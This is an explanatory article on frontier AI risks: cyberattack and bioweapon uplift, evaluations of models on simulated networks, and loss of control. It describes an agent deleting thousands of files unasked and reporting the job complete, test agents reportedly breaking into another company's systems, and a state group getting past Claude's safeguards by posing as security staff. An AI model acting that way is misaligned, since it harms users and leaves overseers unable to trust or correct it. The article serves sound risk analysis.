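# Near-term and existential risks from frontier AI: cyberattacks, biological weapons and unrequested actions

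## What are the near-term risks from frontier AI, and what is existential risk?

Frontier AI refers to systems built on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The label moves to newer models as they appear. A model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to write text, produce computer code, interpret images and do many other tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The definition also includes agents that developers build on these models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, so it can send an email as well as draft one.

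Official discussion of frontier AI focuses mainly on three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help toward biological or chemical weapons, and systems that act beyond what their users asked. People also debate existential risk, the risk that AI could lead to human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. The terms "near-term risk" and "existential risk" overlap, which is one reason it is too simple to treat them as rival subjects, one about today and the other about a distant future, as people often do.

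### Three cases, and who intends the harm

Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a hospital but isn't a good enough hacker to do it alone. He asks a frontier model to examine the software behind the hospital's appointment system. The model finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw that weakens the software's security, and writes an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. The criminal uses the exploit to enter the network, locks the patient records and demands payment to unlock them.

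How much of the harm can be attributed to the model depends on what the criminal could have done without it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the best tools available without it. If he could have bought the same exploit on a criminal forum that afternoon, the uplift is small, even if the attack badly harms the hospital. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that measure uplift. Some participants attempt a task with an AI system, others use a baseline such as ordinary internet access, and the researchers compare the results.

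In the second case, a man with poor laboratory skills wants to make a biological weapon. He has read the scientific literature, but his experiments keep failing and he cannot tell why. A frontier model answers his questions much as an experienced colleague would, pointing out probable mistakes and suggesting what to try next. As in the first case, a person intends the harm. But many of his questions may look just like a struggling student's, so a developer cannot block the whole subject without also blocking useful science.

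Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who can use it. Developers often tie stronger safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they specify in advance. Safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily and that developers cannot recall the models after release.

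In the third case, an office manager asks an agent to sort ten years of documents on a shared drive into one folder per client. The agent sorts most of them, finds several thousand that match no client, deletes those and reports that the job is complete. Neither the manager nor the developer wanted this, and no outsider interfered. The deletion is an unrequested action, meaning something an AI system does that its user or developer neither asked for nor authorised.

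There are two possible explanations for what happened in that office. The agent may have made a mistake and wrongly classified the documents as duplicates. Or its training may have rewarded folders that looked tidy, and the agent pursued tidiness at the expense of what the manager wanted. The second explanation is an example of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a similar line between models that fail at something people want and models that succeed at something people do not want. The distinction matters because a more capable agent should make fewer mistakes of the first kind but could be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

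### Misuse, accident and loss of control

We can first sort these cases by intent. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage, as in both the hospital attack and the weapon case. Chin also classes the weapons risk as intentional harm by humans who exploit a capable model. An accident is unintended harm that people can still stop and repair. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

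Deleting the documents remains an accident if the manager notices the next morning, withdraws the agent's access and restores a backup. If the agent had instead hidden the deletions, copied itself to other machines and carried on working after the manager withdrew its access, the same unrequested action would have been an early step toward loss of control. Unrequested actions therefore lie between the two routes, and where an incident falls depends largely on whether anyone could step in.

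Authors draw these lines differently. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. It considers control lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A runaway agent that engineers bring back under control after a week could meet the panel's definition but not the stricter one. Some disputes about whether loss of control has "already happened" are therefore disagreements about the definition.

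According to the panel, loss of control could occur when an agent has a goal that conflicts with what people intend, is capable enough to act on that goal, and operates in surroundings that leave it room to do so. In its view, all three conditions were present in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. The panel accepts that the OpenAI case showed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it considers the way developers train agents the more serious problem. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

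The same incident shows that the three dangers can overlap, since it was a cyberattack that no criminal ordered. Misuse can lead to the worst outcomes without any AI system escaping human control. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report by Martin for the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites a 2019 survey that asked researchers about scenarios of existential risk from AI. Based on the median answers, war, misuse and other scenarios outside an AI takeover made up around 40% of the probability. The respondents had little confidence in their estimates (a median of 2 out of 7), so the figure is better evidence that researchers took several routes seriously than of how likely each one is.

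### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm. There is no agreed threshold, and laws set different ones. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption to the world's social and political order. Chin treats existential risks as the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Qiao and colleagues put both in a single category of widespread harms that are difficult to reverse. That may be good enough for planning emergency measures, but it blurs a distinction that much of the argument about priorities depends on.

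Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and a pandemic kills 8 million of them, or one in a thousand. This is a catastrophe by Chin's measure, but the 7.992 billion survivors can in time rebuild what they have lost. If the pandemic instead kills 7.2 billion people, or nine in ten, it leaves 800 million, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. That catastrophe is existential only if the survivors' descendants can never recover. If the pandemic kills all 8 billion, it is existential because nobody is left to recover.

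The death toll rises 900-fold between the first pandemic and the second, and only by about a ninth between the second and the third. But only the third is certainly existential, because an existential catastrophe must be permanent. Martin defines it as a situation in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential, which need not involve mass death. One of his scenarios is a worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance makes impossible to overthrow. Permanent loss of control to AI systems could also qualify, even if most people survived.

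Bengio and colleagues follow the usual definition of risk, which combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Extinction is worse than a pandemic with 8 million victims, but whether it is the greater risk depends on how likely each is and how much weight one gives to an irreversible loss.

### Three meanings of "near-term"

When people call a risk near-term, they may mean that the harm could come soon, that it is smaller than extinction, or that there is better evidence for it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found similar confusion in writing on AI ethics. Writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be, and sometimes switched between these halfway through a definition.

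In one of their examples, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. The survey was evidence about timing, so it did not rebut Bostrom's claim about how severe the threat could be.

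The attack on the hospital fits all three meanings. It could come at any time, it would harm one institution and its patients, and Bengio and colleagues count cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence. Other risks may fit only some of the meanings.

An AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions, and it could come soon if present models or those of the next few years give enough help to someone who wants to cause one. The evidence for this risk is much less settled than the evidence for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They add that it remains difficult to tell how much material barriers still hold back someone who has good advice. In a study of existential risk, Martin places bioweapons and cyberattacks in the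 nearest of three periods, ahead of autonomous drones and well ahead of weapons based on nanotechnology. He treats them as both near-term dangers and possible paths to existential catastrophe, although he says that his ratings of the scenarios rest on intuition.

Existential risk is the least well-evidenced harm on the list, but some people think it may be near, which would make it one of the most urgent. ABC News, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), reported that some AI employees and observers now include in their near-term forecasts a scenario in which AI escapes human oversight and kills millions of people, or everyone. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better and better at training itself until people can no longer keep up. The analysts whom the reporter interviewed disagreed sharply. Peter Slattery of MIT gave the scenario some credence but was unsure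 whether the feedback loop is feasible, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood warrants.

Present technology can also have long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could worsen inequality for a very long time, perhaps irreversibly. A researcher who sorts problems only into "today's AI" and "the far future" would probably miss that question.

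"Near-term" is clearest when it refers only to time. A near-term risk is then a harm that present models, or those of the next few years, could cause, regardless of how large the harm would be or how good the evidence for it is. By this definition, help with cyberattacks, help toward biological or chemical weapons, and unrequested actions are all near-term risks. The definition does not rule out any of them becoming catastrophic or even existential.

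### The question of priority

Governments and AI companies have limited money, staff and political attention, so they must decide whether to prioritize harms that have begun or could begin within a few years, or outcomes that would be permanent, even if those are less certain. This is a practical decision for the six US companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and for lawmakers elsewhere.

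People who would start with the familiar harms often argue that those harms are more certain. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by Prunkl and Whittlestone, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot, and asked how anyone could work on the problem productively now. Those who put existential risk first answer that extreme stakes can justify work under uncertainty, especially when there would be no second chance. Qiao and colleagues would match the response to the type of harm. They recommend prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests before release, thresholds set in advance and a way for people to shut the system down. This reduces the need for a single ranking, but a government with one team of evaluators still has to decide what the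 team tests first.

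## How much does AI help people carry out cyberattacks?

Frontier models can now break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. It is harder to tell how much this has changed what criminals and states do, because the most striking results come from tests in which nobody was defending the network, and attackers seldom explain how they work.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker who wants money or secrets first has to choose a target and learn what software it runs and who works there. This takes patience more than skill, and an AI agent can do it for a thousand organisations almost as easily as for one. It can also write convincing messages to their staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts. Some of them said that AI was already improving deepfakes,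 impersonation and phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file).

The attacker then needs a way in. Without a stolen password, they need a vulnerability and an exploit for it. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills. Someone may notice that a particular input crashes a program but not know how to use the crash to take control of the machine. Few people can do either task well, so AI can reduce the skill an attacker needs most at this step.

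AI can also save attackers time, because they often don't need to find a new flaw. When a software maker releases a patch (a correction to its code), the patch shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies haven't patched yet.

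Attackers rarely find what they want on the first computer they enter. They have to work out how the organisation's machines connect, and collect more passwords and privileges until they reach the valuable systems. This takes people many hours, and an AI agent can do much of it. The attackers then copy the data, or lock it and demand payment. AI can help sort stolen files and draft the demands, but someone still has to collect the money and avoid arrest. None of the tests below measures how much AI helps with either of those tasks.

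### Exercises and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began with short "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

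AISI also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With an allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the estimate was 8 months. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9 (2^(12/4.7)).

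Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time, so AISI could no longer measure its limit. None of the exercises would take an expert more than 12 hours, and for many of them AISI had only an expert's guess at how long a person would need.

A real attack strings many such tasks together. To test whether models can do this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in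 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. Trying again only helps the attacker if failure has no consequences, as in these ranges, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access for it.

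### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It separates the research systems from the corporate ones, encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software that detects attacks on individual machines. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route that the designers planted for the model to find.

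AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models reached the goal of the Zero Energy cyber range in every run that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never reached it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's time and about two-fifths of its cost. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost around $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

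How the models won may matter more than their score. They had an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked recent patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help.

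The most important thing missing from the network was a security team. Suppose that each hour of an intruder's activity carries a 10% chance that someone notices and cuts off access. An agent that needs 15.4 hours would then go unnoticed about 20% of the time, and one that needs 5.3 hours about 57% of the time. The 10% is invented, but the example shows why speed matters to an attacker. It also shows why twelve successful attacks out of twelve on an unwatched network don't imply a similar success rate on a watched one.

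Not all of the simplifications made the attack easier. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines found on real networks. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

### What developers and outside testers report

OpenAI's highest capability threshold for cyberattacks is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch in November, and AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view of both Astra models.

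The outside evaluator Irregular drew more cautious conclusions in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

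This result probably doesn't contradict AISI's, although both tested GPT-6 Astra. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, and a network with some protections turned off and no active defenders is far from the hardest target one could build. A range without defenders also tests evasion less than any other skill, and evasion was the one skill that barely improved here.

Anthropic's figures come from a different test, CyScenarioBench, which requires models to complete a whole attack scenario. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, so not all frontier models had these abilities in the first half of 2026.

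All of these tests measure what a model can do alone, so none of them measures uplift, which requires a trial that compares people with and without the model. The result also depends on who takes part. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 10% to 60% for novices and from 90% to 95% for experts. The uplift is 50 percentage points for novices and 5 for experts, so a single figure would mislead. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. An agent that can finish Zero Energy by itself would probably give a novice an ability he never had, but we can't infer how much it would add to a skilled team.

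### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious "zero-days", which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all the flaws without human steering.

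Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that build or defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It reasoned that others would soon build similar models and might be less careful with them, so defenders should use the time to find and fix what vulnerabilities they could. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to the programme, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

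On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met urgently with the heads of some of the largest US banks, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported three days later. Bessent and Powell summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, among others, to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources said that Powell's presence signalled concern about the financial system as a whole and had nothing to do with the Trump administration's legal fight with Anthropic.

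Officials outside the United States were also alarmed. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". But none of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser exploit that let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

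Many security practitioners thought the reaction excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted a vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos, who said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its claims.

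Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the answer differed for the two skills. It measured exploitation with an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build an exploit. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people saw little difference between the two models because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

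The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun to search much harder, and Anthropic paid for a good deal of that work. The increase could therefore have come from more searching rather than better models.

Epoch AI's best counterexample is curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is only one piece of software, and an exceptionally clean one, so this result isn't conclusive. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a version of its Firefox browser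 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was about as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. It thought Mythos was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Schneier's flat denial and the claim that Mythos transformed the search for flaws therefore both go further than the evidence supports. There is much stronger evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws.

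### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude as an agent to attack roughly thirty targets around the world and had succeeded in a small number of cases. According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, the hackers got past the model's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate cybersecurity organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. Because the group was organised and had state backing, the campaign is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it enables novices to carry out cyber espionage.

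Thieves stole far more money, about $6.3 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as the news site The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

People disagree about whether the Binance theft was an "AI attack". The security executive Ori Segal argued, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the only novelty was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance. The other steps needed no AI. On this reading, we can learn little from the theft about how much AI helps attackers. But it does show that AI can weaken security in another way, because a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems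 also gives attackers one more thing to take over.

Single cases can't show whether AI-assisted attacks have become more common. The best evidence on this comes from the NCSC, and that evidence changed during the autumn. In September, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in known vulnerabilities. Then on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

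The attackers used software that security professionals had written to test their own defences, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that a typical attacker would already have everything their tools offered. A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean an equal rise in attacks overall, because some criminals may only have switched to AI from other tools.

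### What AI makes possible and what it makes cheaper

The NCSC's findings suggest that AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. Even without new techniques, cheaper attacks can make it profitable to target organisations that were previously too small to be worth robbing. Suppose a small clinic would pay $20,000 to get its records back, and an attack has a 10% chance of extracting the money. The attack is worth $2,000 on average, so a criminal who would have to pay a specialist $10,000 leaves the clinic alone. If an AI agent does the same work for $200, the criminal can expect to make $1,800, so he attacks this clinic and any others like it.

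Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made much the same point in November. He said the risk arose because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on an enormous scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Whether AI makes an attack possible or only reduces the time and money it takes depends on the attacker. An intelligence service with enough time and money could already break into a network like Zero Energy, but a lone criminal without training could not. A person could have found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but apparently nobody with the skill had spent enough time on that code. The models came closest to doing something new in Zero Energy, where they devised techniques for problems that nobody had prepared for them.

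In July 2025, experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental. One of them explained that criminals who already make plenty of money have no reason to build new tools. That was sensible then, but it is a weaker explanation now that criminals can download ready-made tools. The roundtable also predates Mythos Preview by nine months.

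### Can defenders fix the flaws first?

A model that finds a vulnerability for a criminal can also find it for the software's developer. The developer has some advantages because it has the full source code, it can check a program before anyone uses it, and a single fix protects every customer who installs it. Some roundtable participants expected AI to help defenders close vulnerabilities too quickly for attackers to keep up, and thought attackers would then turn to deceiving people.

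Project Glasswing offers some support for this. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic hopes that such models will eventually make important software far safer.

The same update shows that checking and patching lag behind discovery. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75, or 14%. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers customarily have before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches. But it admitted that the model was adding to an already overloaded system.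 Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

A patch only helps once people install it. Organisations often test patches first to make sure nothing crashes, and many require taking systems offline. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch. Axios reports that Mythos built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. It also built 8 for flaws in the core of Windows, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours.

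Suppose a hospital installs patches 30 days after their release. If a skilled attacker needs 21 days to turn a patch into an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 9 days. If a model needs 6 hours, the hospital is exposed for almost all 30. The period of exposure more than triples, even though the hospital patches as quickly as before and the software maker has done what it should. Some old equipment is even more exposed because its manufacturer no longer produces patches. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses of this sort.

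Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, which is another, less technical reason to think that attackers gain more from it. A criminal loses little if his agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose defensive agent crashes the same server suffers the disruption it was trying to prevent. The roundtable's participants found that regulation, the cost of fitting new tools into old systems and the need to explain automated decisions all slow defenders down.

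Restricted access can give defenders a head start, but probably a short one. AISI found that open-weight models were closer behind the frontier on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. It could not say whether they would match the latest jumps as quickly. Anthropic has widened access since April, and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. Safeguards on commercial models help but are imperfect. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models have no comparable protection once someone has removed their safeguards.

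AI seems likely to favour defenders of new, well-maintained software and attackers of everything else, at least for the next few years. Large technology companies can check their code before release and push out fixes quickly. A small hospital with old machines has to wait for others to produce fixes and then find time to install them.

### When AI research changes cryptography

A patch repairs one program, but a vast number of programs rely on the same few methods of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. If one of those methods fails, every program that uses it has to switch to another.

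On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to The Record's article *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, which gives defenders more reason to trust them.

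The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. Roughly, this means that the number of steps for a problem of size n grows like 2^((log n)^c), where c is a constant, rather than like 2^n. With n = 1,024, base-2 logarithms and c = 2, the first formula gives 2^100 steps and the second gives 2^1,024. Even 2^100 steps are far too many for any computer to run, so an algorithm can be a major theoretical advance and still have no immediate use to an attacker.

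A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

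In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Switching before a method fails is important because a spy can copy encrypted files today and keep them until someone finds a way to read them. No later patch will protect those copies.

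## How much does AI help people make biological or chemical weapons?

A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but a person has to grow bacteria or mix chemicals, or at least load the machines that do. Frontier models now answer written questions about laboratory work better than most specialists, yet the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit for novices. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones no longer make some of the mistakes that held those novices back.

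### From intent to attack

An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the pathogen or poison, and release it so that it harms people. Failure at any stage stops the attack. Suppose he has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of acquiring what he needs, a 5% chance of producing the weapon and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. His overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1%. If AI guarantees him a sound plan, his overall chance only doubles, to 0.2%. If AI instead raises his chance of producing the weapon from 5% to 50%, his overall chance rises tenfold, to 1%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why evidence that AI writes good plans isn't enough to determine how dangerous it is.

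Production is also where tacit knowledge matters most. This is skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys poorly. A beginner can read in a protocol that she must keep a culture sterile, but if mould appears, she can't learn from it which movement of her hands let the mould in. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on this obstacle. Writing for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, they say they think the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Experiments can test how fast a novice can pick up such skills, with or without AI.

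### Planning exercises in 2024

The earliest trials tested only planning. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran one for RAND, an American research organisation, and published it as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Thirty-six people with different levels of experience planned biological attacks in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Compared with the plans of the internet-only teams, those written with one model scored slightly worse and those written with the other slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

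In OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students answered questions about the steps of making a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Graders marked the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these gains was large enough to rule out chance. The experts' larger gains are still interesting because most later trials studied only novices.

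Both trials are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and nobody in either trial had to make anything.

### When models overtook the virologists

In 2025 SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems virologists encounter in the laboratory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with five statements has 2^5 = 32 possible answers, so a random guess will be right about 3% of the time.

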